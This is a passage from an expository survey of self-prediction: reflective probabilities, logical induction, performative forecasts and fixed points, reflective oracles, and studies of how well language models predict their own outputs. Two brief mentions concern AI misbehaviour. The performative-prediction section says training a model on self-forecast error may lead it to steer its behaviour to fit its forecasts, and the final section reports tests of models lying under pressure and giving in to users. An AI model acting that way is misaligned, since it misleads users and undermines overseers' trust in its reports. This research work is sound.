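Later work made the probabilities more concrete. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* addresses Christiano's question of whether a formula can define probabilities that reflect on that same formula. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right values, though it cannot determine when they have settled. Full computability is harder to achieve. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine several natural ways of assigning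 probabilities to sentences of arithmetic and show that no formula of arithmetic can define those probabilities. Weakening their assumptions in the most natural way makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

### A principle that the system cannot expect itself to obey

The reflection principle describes the system from the outside, but the system's own language can also express it. Let R be the sentence "$P$ is coherent and obeys the reflection principle for all sentences and all bounds" in that language. A later theorem shows that any coherent system obeying the principle must assign R probability 0. The theorem came out of an attempt to build a logic for reasoning about reflective oracles, which are devices that answer questions about programs that can consult those same devices.

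Suppose such a system gave R a probability of 0.1. Let B be equivalent to "$P(B)$ is below 0.95". By the same argument as for A, $P(B)$ must be 0.95.

Suppose we assume R within the theory. R covers every number that the theory might count as a bound, so it applies even if $P(B)$ differs from 0.95 by only an infinitesimal. If $P(B)$ were below 0.95, it would have to be 1, and if it were above 0.95, it would have to be 0. So it is exactly 0.95, and B is false. The theory therefore proves that R and B cannot both be true. Since the system gives R a probability of 0.1, it can give B at most 0.9, which contradicts $P(B) = 0.95$. If R had a smaller probability, a threshold closer to 1 would give the same contradiction.

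A system can obey the principle while being certain that its probabilities are coherent. Another system can be certain of both parts of R, but then it does not obey the principle. Much as with Löb's theorem, a designer can prove something reassuring about the system that the system cannot accept about itself.

### Probabilities as prices in a market

A further drawback of coherent probabilities for self-prediction is that a system can never be unsure of a calculation merely because it has not yet done it. If one statement implies another, the implied statement must be at least as probable. A system that gives full probability to the axioms must therefore give full probability to everything that follows from them, including the fact that Counter prints 26.

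*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners who need time to work things out. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant et al., 2017), states the main theorems without the proofs. The reasoner's probabilities are prices in an imaginary stock market. On day $n$, the market sets a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in the sentence $\varphi$. The share is worth one dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps publishing theorems.

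A trader is a program that decides, in time polynomial in $n$, which shares to buy and sell on day $n$. Its orders must depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but the possible value of its cash and shares has no upper limit over time. The market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits it.

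Many properties follow from this condition. If the price of a sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, so every price must eventually settle. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches one dollar as $n$ grows, even if the theorem prover proves it only much later. Otherwise a trader could buy the underpriced shares and wait for the proofs. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

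The halting problem does not prevent this, because prices only have to be approximately right, and only eventually. If a fast program can list a series of programs that never stop, then for any computable function $f$, the price of "the $n$th program stops within $f(n)$ steps" approaches 0 as $n$ grows. The price of "Peano arithmetic has a proof of a contradiction at most $f(n)$ symbols long" also approaches 0, even when $f$ grows extremely fast. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which puts no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

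### How the prices are set

Garrabrant and colleagues also construct a logical inductor. Its Budgeter subroutine alters traders to keep them within a budget, and its TradingFirm subroutine combines them into a single trader that would exploit the market if any efficient trader could. MarketMaker then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

Suppose a market has one sentence and a trader who orders $3 - 5x$ shares when the price is $x$, where a negative order is a sale. The trader buys below 60 cents and sells above it, so at 60 cents it makes no trade and cannot profit. In general, each price can be raised when the trader would buy and lowered when the trader would sell, while staying between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this procedure leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost a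 full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make money. MarketMaker approximates such prices by brute force, closely enough to limit the trader's gain to $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ and so to one dollar in total.

The construction depends on the rule that orders must change continuously with price. A trader who bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any price from 50 cents up would place an order at every price between $0 and $1. Such a trader reacts to prices as abruptly as the contrarian program reacts to forecasts.

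### What the market reveals about its own prices

A statement about today's prices is itself a sentence with a price today. The market can handle such statements because it sets all of a day's prices together. Its introspection theorem concerns sentences $\varphi_n$ and bounds $a_n$ and $b_n$ that a fast program can list. Choose any efficiently computable margins $\delta_n > 0$ that tend to 0. Then there are errors $\varepsilon_n > 0$, which also tend to 0, such that

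- if $a_n + \delta_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b_n - \delta_n$, then $P_n(\text{“}a_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b_n\text{”}) > 1 - \varepsilon_n$;
- if $P_n(\varphi_n)$ is not between $a_n - \delta_n$ and $b_n + \delta_n$, then $P_n(\text{“}a_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b_n\text{”}) < \varepsilon_n$.

For example, let the bounds be 0.6 and 0.8 and the margin $1/n$, which is 0.01 on day 100. If the price of $\varphi_{100}$ on day 100 is 0.7, the price of "this price is between 0.6 and 0.8" is more than $1 - \varepsilon_{100}$. If the price of $\varphi_{100}$ is 0.5, the price of that statement is less than $\varepsilon_{100}$. If the price of $\varphi_{100}$ is 0.605, the theorem gives no guarantee, because 0.605 is within 0.01 of the lower bound. The margins serve the same purpose as the strict inequalities in the reflection principle, and here a program can compute the prices.

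Now let $\chi_n$ be equivalent to "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below $p$". By the paradox-resistance theorem, the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ tends to $p$. If prices were well below $p$ on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could profit by buying their shares, which would each pay a dollar. If prices were well above $p$ on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be false, and a trader could profit by selling.

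With $p = 0.8$, the prices come so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side they are on. Among the sentences so far, the share that is true comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again. When it does, about four in five of the prices were just below 80 cents and one in five was at or just above it, so the average squared error is about

$$0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16.$$

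A system that always forecast 0.79 would have an error of 0.0441. A logical inductor cannot stick to 0.79, because a trader would then buy every day for 79 cents and receive a dollar. The inductor is therefore calibrated in a way that the constant forecaster is not, but its error is almost four times as large. Caie would presumably prefer the more accurate forecaster.

With $p = 0.5$, the prices hover around 50 cents, and the error approaches 0.25, the lowest value possible for this event.

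### Trusting a later self

A logical inductor also has a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a formal theory. The probability it gives a sentence today gets ever closer to the probability it expects, on average, to give it on any chosen later day. That alone would not amount to trust. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner who gives a sentence probability 0.5 could expect to give it 0 later if it is true and 1 if it is false. The average is still 0.5, but the later beliefs would all be wrong.

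The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, if the market assumes that a later price of $\varphi$ will be above 95 cents, its price for $\varphi$ under that assumption is now at least 95 cents. To state this precisely, let $I_n$ be a number that is 1 if the later price of $\varphi_n$ is clearly above $p_n$, 0 if it is not above $p_n$, and in between if it is only slightly above. Let $\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)$ be 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let $\mathbb{E}_n$ be the expected value according to the prices on day $n$. Then

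$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\big) \gtrsim p_n \cdot \mathbb{E}_n(I_n),$$

where $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall of the left side tends to 0 as $n$ grows. If the market considers such high later prices ever less likely, both sides tend to 0 and the theorem promises very little.

The step in $I_n$ must be gradual because some sentences are about later prices. Let $\varphi$ be "this sentence's price will be below 0.5 next year". Someone who learns that next year's price will be exactly 0.5 should conclude that $\varphi$ is false, and should not adopt 0.5 as today's price. A sharp cut-off at 0.5 would give today's market this kind of exact information, which could be used to correct the later price. A gradual step reveals only that the later price will be very close to 0.5, so 0.5 is a sensible price today as well.

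Philosophers have long debated a similar principle, also called Reflection, which says that an agent's present probabilities should match its estimates of its future ones. Its defenders argue that anyone who violates it can be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Critics reply that this argument assumes the agent knows its own present probabilities. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, trace the disagreement to whether agents who lack that knowledge are known to act reliably on their probabilities. In a logical inductor, trust and introspection both follow from the condition on traders, so neither has to be assumed, but both hold only approximately.

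### What logical induction lacks

None of these theorems guarantees anything on a particular day. A logical inductor remains one even if the prices of its first million days are replaced with arbitrary numbers, because no trader can make unlimited profits in finitely many days. In the introspection theorem, $\varepsilon_n$ tends to 0, but $\varepsilon_{100}$ might still be 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor, that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and that it is "ultimately impractical". It has to combine an ever-growing collection of traders and search by brute force for a price for every sentence they trade.

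The theorems are also about series of sentences that a fast program can list. For a question that comes up only once, such as whether a system will approve one specific design next Tuesday, they guarantee only that the probability assigned to it eventually settles, which may be long after Tuesday.

A logical inductor does not choose actions, or even which questions to think about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) develops a related standard for agents that do choose. It begins by observing that assuming an agent knows every logical truth creates liar-like contradictions when the agent's environment can refer to the agent. It replaces traders with hypotheses that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that deliver the rewards they promise. A hypothesis can take a forecast about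 the agent into account, but the agent relies on a hypothesis because of the rewards it delivers, so an accurate description of the agent helps the hypothesis only as far as it leads to better choices.

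## Forecasts that remain true after the system has reacted to them

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy reliably, because people would act on any forecast from a trusted source and so change the outcome. But a market may react less strongly than the contrarian program, which does the exact opposite of each forecast, so some forecast may still be true after everyone has acted on it.

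### Published forecasts of elections and prices

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the first mathematical response to the problem of forecasts changing what they predict back to two papers from 1954. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a forecast can attract voters to the leading candidate or to the one behind. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices and distinguished private forecasts, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. All three argued that a public forecast can come true if the forecaster allows for people's reaction to it.

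Suppose that publishing a vote share $x$ for a candidate leads to an actual share of

$$R(x) = 0.6 - 0.3x,$$

because some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe. A forecast of 60% produces 42%, and a forecast of 42% produces 47.4%. The forecast comes true if $x = 0.6 - 0.3x$, which gives $x = 0.6/1.3 \approx 0.46$. This value is a *fixed point* of the reaction, since $R$ returns it unchanged.

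The forecaster can find the fixed point on paper by using each result as the next forecast. Starting from 60%, this gives 42%, 47.4%, 45.8% and 46.3%, and each step cuts the distance to the fixed point by 70%. By a theorem of Stefan Banach, there is exactly one fixed point, and this method converges to it, if any change in the forecast changes the outcome by at most some constant fraction, below 1, of that change.

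The calculation requires the forecaster to know $R$. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast. If voters react only half as strongly as expected, the true reaction is $0.6 - 0.15x$. The forecast of 46% then produces a result of 53%, so the forecaster has predicted defeat for a candidate who wins. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of public forecasts are the same as those of private ones, but credibility is an additional difficulty.

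In Palacio-Vera's own model, however, a correct public forecast is possible when people revise their expectations after each mistake and many of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. The forecaster does not need to know how far people will believe the forecast.

### Brouwer's theorem

The election formula is a straight line, but a fixed point exists for any reaction that meets two conditions. Forecasts and outcomes must lie in the same closed interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends. The reaction must also be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

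To see why, consider $R(x) - x$, the outcome minus the forecast. Because outcomes lie between 0 and 1, this difference is at least zero at $x = 0$ and at most zero at $x = 1$. It is also continuous, so it must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast there is true. Simon put this as a drawing exercise. Nobody can draw a line from the left side of a square to the right side without touching the diagonal, unless the pencil leaves the paper or the square.

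The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved the general theorem that every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The theorem holds in any finite number of dimensions, so it also covers forecasts of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties.

If either condition fails, there may be no fixed point. When the interval excludes its endpoints, the reaction $R(x) = x/2$ has no fixed point, because the only candidate is 0. Continuity fails for an event that happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. The outcome drops from 1 to 0 at 0.5 and never equals the forecast. If a system accepts only the forecasts 0 and 1 and always does the opposite, the possible forecasts do not form an interval, and neither comes true.

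Votes come in whole numbers, so no election is strictly continuous. With a million voters and the reaction above, rounded to the nearest vote, a forecast of 461,538 votes produces 461,539, and a forecast of 461,539 produces 461,538. No whole number is exactly right, though either forecast is off by only one vote. Continuity is therefore an idealisation, but a good one when the thresholds at which individual voters change their minds are spread out, because their abrupt decisions then add up to a nearly smooth total.

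Economists disagree about how often the conditions hold in practice. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets under uncertainty and found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) argued that in most cases where public forecasts defeat themselves, at least one correct forecast exists in principle.

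### Tossing a coin instead of reversing the forecast

A system that reverses yes/no forecasts can have a fixed point if its reactions are probabilistic. Suppose an agent is told that it will act with probability $p$, and then acts with probability $1 - p$. If it is told 90%, it acts 10% of the time. But the function $1 - p$ is continuous and has a fixed point at $p = 0.5$, so an agent told 50% acts half the time, as forecast.

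A forecast of 0.5 gives no information about the individual act, and its squared error is always 0.25. It also does not remain true for a program that prints 1 exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, because that program does not toss a coin.

The forecaster can toss the coin instead. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, lets the outcome depend on the very forecast that the forecaster draws, in any way whatever, continuous or not. Forecasts $p$ and outcomes $y$ lie between 0 and 1, and $x$ stands for what the forecaster knows about the case. The forecasts count as valid if

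$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every test $c$ in a chosen collection. A test gives different weights to errors in different cases, for example more weight to errors about older patients. The papers of 1954 proved only that correct forecasts exist, whereas Perdomo shows how to find valid ones efficiently for many collections of tests. The method learns from observed outcomes, and four times as many observations roughly halve the error.

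How much a forecast's validity tells us depends on the tests used. For the event with the 0.5 threshold, a forecaster that picks 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability passes a test of overall averages, but no method can pass tests that check forecasts below 0.5 separately from those at or above it.

### When the true forecast has the worst score

A fixed point is not necessarily the forecast with the smallest error. Suppose an agency publishes a probability $p$ that a bank will fail, and worried customers withdraw their money in response, so that the bank fails with probability $0.2 + 0.6p$. The only fixed point is $p = 0.5$.

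| Published forecast | Chance of failure | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only true forecast has the largest error of any forecast, including those not in the table. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts can pass every bounded test and still have the worst possible error once we count their effect on outcomes.

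Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how a forecaster can reduce errors by learning what will happen or by steering events towards something easier to forecast. An agency that always publishes 0% is steering, and it keeps most of the banks open even though it understates the risk. An agency that publishes 50% sees half of the banks fail, and its records give it no reason to change because they contain no cases with a different forecast.

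A *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, gives an honest forecast the best expected score if the forecast does not affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that this incentive fails when the forecast affects the event. Even if the reaction is weak enough that there is a single fixed point (a forecast that remains true after the system reacts to it), another forecast can score better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. Training a system to minimise the error of its forecasts about itself may therefore teach it to use them to change its behaviour instead of describing it.

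### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, extend the coin toss from a single reaction to all programs at once. Their programs can toss coins and query an oracle $O$. A query $(M, p)$ asks whether program $M$ prints 1 with a probability above $p$, and $M$ may itself query $O$, even about $M$. If $M$ is certain to stop and print 0 or 1, a *reflective* oracle obeys two rules:

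- if $M$ prints 1 with a probability above $p$, then $O(M,p)$ is always 1;
- if $M$ prints 1 with a probability below $p$, then $O(M,p)$ is always 0.

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose between them at random with any odds.

This freedom lets the oracle handle a contrarian program. Let $M$ print $1 - O(M, 0.5)$, and let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then $M$ prints 1 with probability $1 - q$. If $q$ were 0.3, $M$ would print 1 with probability 0.7, and the first rule would require the oracle to answer 1 every time. If $q$ were 0.8, $M$ would print 1 with probability 0.2, and the second rule would require the oracle to answer 0 every time. Only $q = 0.5$ is consistent with both rules. If $M$ uses the threshold 0.8 instead, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.2, so $M$ prints 1 with probability 0.8.

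A program can still estimate its own probability precisely. Ten queries, each halving the remaining range, narrow it down to about one part in a thousand. But the program cannot confirm an exact value. If the oracle reported ties, no report would be true of a program that printed 1 whenever the report was "exactly 0.5" and otherwise printed whichever output the oracle had reported as less likely.

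For programs that may run forever, the second rule becomes "if $M$ prints 0 with a probability above $1 - p$, the answer is always 0". A program that never prints anything triggers neither rule, so the oracle may give either answer. A reflective oracle therefore need not reveal which programs stop.

### Why such an oracle exists

Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly, because the required answer jumps from 0 to 1 as the program's probability passes $p$. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem covers rules that permit a set of responses to each point. The points must again form a closed, bounded and convex set. Each point must have at least one permitted response, its permitted responses must form a convex set, and any limit of permitted point-response pairs must also be permitted. If these conditions hold, some point is a permitted response to itself.

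Below the threshold $p$, the only permitted probability of answering 1 is 0, and above $p$ it is 1. At $p$, every probability from 0 to 1 is permitted, which fills the gap with a vertical line. The jump therefore meets these requirements. A rule that permitted only one probability at $p$ would violate the requirement about limits.

The proof handles all programs at once. It starts with an arbitrary list that gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the probability that each program prints 1. The two rules determine which oracle probabilities are consistent with the program probabilities. Each program's probability must also match its probability after one step of computation. If the step is a fair coin toss, it must equal the average of the probabilities after heads and after tails. If the step is a query, the average is weighted by the oracle's probability of giving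 each answer.

The list is infinitely long, so Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem guarantees that at least one list is consistent with itself, and the probabilities it gives for the oracle's answers define a reflective oracle.

### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute the oracle's answers. If a program could compute the odds of the oracle's answer about that program, it could print whichever digit those odds ruled out. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) nevertheless construct a limit-computable reflective oracle in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

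Their program numbers all queries. At stage $k$, it assigns each of the first $k$ queries a probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and checks whether any result so far violates the rules. If none does, it moves on to stage $k + 1$, adding a query and refining the earlier probabilities slightly. If no refinement works, it goes back and tries another assignment. Each stage has finitely many possible assignments, so the program revises each stage only finitely often.

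Nobody can tell when the last revision has happened. The number of possible assignments also grows quickly, from 729 for the first three queries at stage 3 to about $10^{30}$ for the first ten at stage 10.

The same construction confirms that reflective oracles cannot solve the halting problem. If an oracle's answers always showed whether a program halts, a program could use them to compute, in finite time, the odds of the oracle's answer about that program, and then contradict it.

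### Agents that model one another

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's text. If each could predict the other's choice and used the prediction to win, both would win the same round, which is impossible because their choices cannot both match and differ.

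With a reflective oracle, each player can treat the other as an ordinary part of its environment. Let $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ be a player's expected payoffs from its two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player queries the oracle about a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this exceeds one half. If action 1 is worth 0.9 and action 0 is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.7, so the oracle answers 1 and the player takes action 1. If the two are worth the same, the oracle may choose at random. In Matching Pennies this leaves both players choosing heads half the time.

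Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players always reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own. The randomness in the players' behaviour comes from the oracle's answers.

Leike and colleagues study agents that must learn how other agents behave. A Bayesian agent starts with probabilities for hypotheses about the other players and updates them as the game proceeds. To learn reliably, it must give the true hypothesis a positive probability at the start, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This is difficult when the other players are learning too, because an agent that reasons optimally about a class of strategies usually falls outside that class.

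For example, some strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies belongs to the same class, so two learners that choose such replies can predict each other. If the class also includes copying the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class. Leike and colleagues show that the class of all programs with access to a reflective oracle is large enough to include its own optimal learners.

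A grain of truth is not enough for players to approach a Nash equilibrium if they do not know which game they are in. For example, suppose two agents play Matching Pennies, and each begins almost certain that departing from its habits will bring zero reward forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second loses two rounds out of three but never tries anything else. Agents that explore enough do come ever closer to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game. They can explore, for instance, by drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting as if it were true for a sufficiently long period, and then drawing again.

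A later and longer paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), extends the oracles from zeros and ones to larger sets of symbols, with separate types for actions and observations. It again gives limit-computable strategies that approach equilibrium when the game is unknown. Leike and colleagues call their own results purely theoretical, and limit-computability does not make them practical.

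### An agent that predicts its own actions

In most of this work, the agent predicts its surroundings and chooses its actions separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that also predicts its own actions. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe" that describes the environment and the agent together. The agent therefore starts out uncertain about itself, and every action it takes is evidence about what kind of agent it is.

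If the agent initially gives the true universe positive probability, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, including those of its own actions. But the agent chooses actions partly based on its predictions, so the true universe contains the predictor. A predictor that weighs all ordinary programs is not itself an ordinary program, so its hypotheses would not include a universe that contained it.

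Meulemans and colleagues construct agents whose predictions about one another can be consistent, but the construction requires a reflective oracle. The agents begin with a prior that covers all computable universes and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. The main result is that these agents can have a grain of truth, meaning that their prior gives nonzero probability to the true universe, even when that universe contains them and others like them.

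An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, with the payoffs given earlier, an agent that expects the copy to make the same choice as it does will expect 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it cooperates. Standard game theory recommends defecting because it treats the copy's choice as fixed. Decision theorists still disagree about which choice is rational, and an accurate self-model does not settle the question.

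The agents are guaranteed to approach a state in which each acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs about the universe. Those beliefs can remain wrong about actions the agent never takes, since it never sees their results. Its predictions are also not guaranteed to converge by any particular time, so an agent may make many poor forecasts about itself first.

### Several true forecasts

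A fixed point need not be unique. Let $M$ be a program that prints whatever $O(M, 0.5)$ returns. An oracle that always answers 1 to this query is correct, as is one that always answers 0 or one that tosses a fair coin, so the program's text does not determine which forecast is true. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle therefore determines which one is played.

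The same happens with continuous reactions. Suppose that when a forecaster publishes that a share $x$ of a bank's customers will empty their accounts, a share $3x^2 - 2x^3$ do so. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% all come true. If the forecaster keeps publishing the latest result as the next forecast, starting at 49% leads towards 0%, and starting at 51% leads towards a full bank run. Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone does what they expect others to do, the forecaster's credibility becomes the main obstacle to a correct public forecast. A private forecaster who knew everything about the customers except the published forecast could not tell which outcome would follow.

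### The cost of finding one

A fixed point of a continuous reaction is easy to find when the forecast is a single number. If a forecast of 50% leads to an outcome above 50%, there is a fixed point above 50%, and if it leads to an outcome below 50%, there is one below. Repeating this test at the midpoint of the remaining range, for twenty tests in total, narrows the range to about one millionth, however steep the reaction.

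A forecasting model with many adjustable parameters is much harder to handle. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, look for a *stable* model, which still fits best after people have reacted to it. They measure the strength of the reaction by a number $\rho$, which depends on how far the data shift and on how the errors are scored. In the election example, $\rho$ is 0.3 with squared error. When $\rho$ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to a stable model by at most $\rho$, so repeated retraining converges.

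Retraining can fail when a change in the forecast changes the outcome by the same amount. If a forecast of $x$ produces an outcome of $1 - x$, a forecast of 0.3 produces 0.7, and retraining on 0.7 produces 0.3 again. Averaging the first forecast and its outcome gives the fixed point 0.5 in one step, so the failure comes only from the retraining method.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when $\rho$ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem that computer scientists think is unlikely to have an efficient solution method. For an error tolerance of 0.001, hard cases occur with $\rho$ no higher than about 1.07, even if the scoring is quadratic and the reaction linear. The researchers also prove, without assuming that no efficient method exists, that any method that learns about the reaction only by retraining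 needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These are worst cases, and a particular system may react in a way that makes its fixed point easy to find. Perdomo's random forecasts don't require a search for stable parameters, because they only have to pass the chosen tests. For reflective oracles, a finite set of queries reduces to a game if the programs involved query the oracle only about one another and make a limited number of queries. For example, ten queries about programs that each query the oracle at most three times lead to a game with 70 players, and any Nash equilibrium of that game gives the answers.

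## How well language models predict themselves

None of the theorems gives the accuracy of a particular system's self-model, so researchers have to measure it. Much of the recent work concerns language models, neural networks that take a text and compute a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the model picks the next one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so anyone can check a forecast of its output by running it.

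### Training a model to forecast its own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models hypothetical questions about their own output. For example, they might show a model the start of a number sequence and ask whether it would continue with an even or an odd number. They checked the prediction against what the model wrote when given only the sequence in a separate run. They asked about a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the hypothetical and simply continue the sequence. They also did not let the model write out reasoning before making its prediction.

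Binder and colleagues trained language models on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, then tested how well they predicted their behaviour on kinds of prompts that the training had not included. A model can score well on such a test by always guessing the most common answer. If it continues 80% of sequences with an even number, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time. Before training, the models did about as well as this rule. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, though the model still did not beat the rule for some properties, such as the third word of its output.

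An outside observer could also have learned GPT-4o's habits from those examples. Binder and colleagues therefore tested whether a model predicts itself better than a second model trained on the same examples of its behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was the more capable model overall. They took this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a system can use information about itself that outside observers lack. When they then changed a trained model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself, its forecasts shifted to match the new behaviour.

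Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may compute its answer internally and then use it to work out the property it was asked to predict. This would be a small simulation of itself, possible only if the network can finish both steps before it outputs anything. That would fit their finding that models did badly at predicting properties of long outputs, such as stories.

### Models that resemble each other

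GPT-4o and Llama differ in design and training data, so Llama may have had an advantage merely because it is more similar to itself than GPT-4o is. Comparing nearly identical models would be fairer. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared 21 open models without giving them special training. Some of these models differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

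Song and colleagues measured each model's grammatical preferences in two ways. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and they also asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a very similar model. On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, one model's answers matched another's probabilities more closely when the two models were more similar, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity effect would predict. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result.

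The models usually picked the grammatical sentence under both methods, so they had no general difficulty with the question. But the two methods often gave different answers for the same pair of sentences. Agreement between them was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did no better than a simple rule before special training. Training might give models access to themselves that they otherwise lack. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using yes/no claims about their behaviour. Training on records of their own behaviour made both models much better at judging these claims. But each model learned to judge claims about the other just as well, so the useful information was in the records.

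Some apparent self-knowledge needs no records either. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model correctly identified its own temperature after writing a sentence. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence did equally well. A high temperature makes text erratic in a way any reader can notice.

### Forecasts without special training

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports that models have privileged access even without special training. In one task, a model predicts a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its own reply to a prompt. Scores ranged from 38% to 60%. In another, the model sees one of its replies and has to identify which of five similar questions produced it. Random guessing would score 20%, and the models scored between 36% and 61%. In a third, a model writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of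 the model guesses the word. Every model scored above 90%, so this task barely distinguishes between them.

Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the comparison did not include near-twins of the kind Song and colleagues used, so similarity could explain some or all of the gap.

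Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 ten times to choose between two actions in an ethical dilemma after long reasoning. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the model's immediate choices were. The researchers conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour before carrying it out.

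Another possible explanation is that the model found a better answer to the dilemma, one that more reasoning would also have reached. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of a different model, Qwen3-32B, makes this plausible. Asking that model for a prediction caused the network to draw on more of the text than asking for an immediate choice did, and they conjecture that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. One could test this explanation by asking the original model to predict what a different careful reasoner would choose. If those predictions matched the model's own later choices as well as its self-predictions did, the original result would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

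### Descriptions that fit any assistant

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared language models' forecasts of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour on nine tests, including tests of bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. For giving in to users, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school or university subject. They then asked 12 model versions to forecast these rates and scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that forecasts and measured rates rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

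| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
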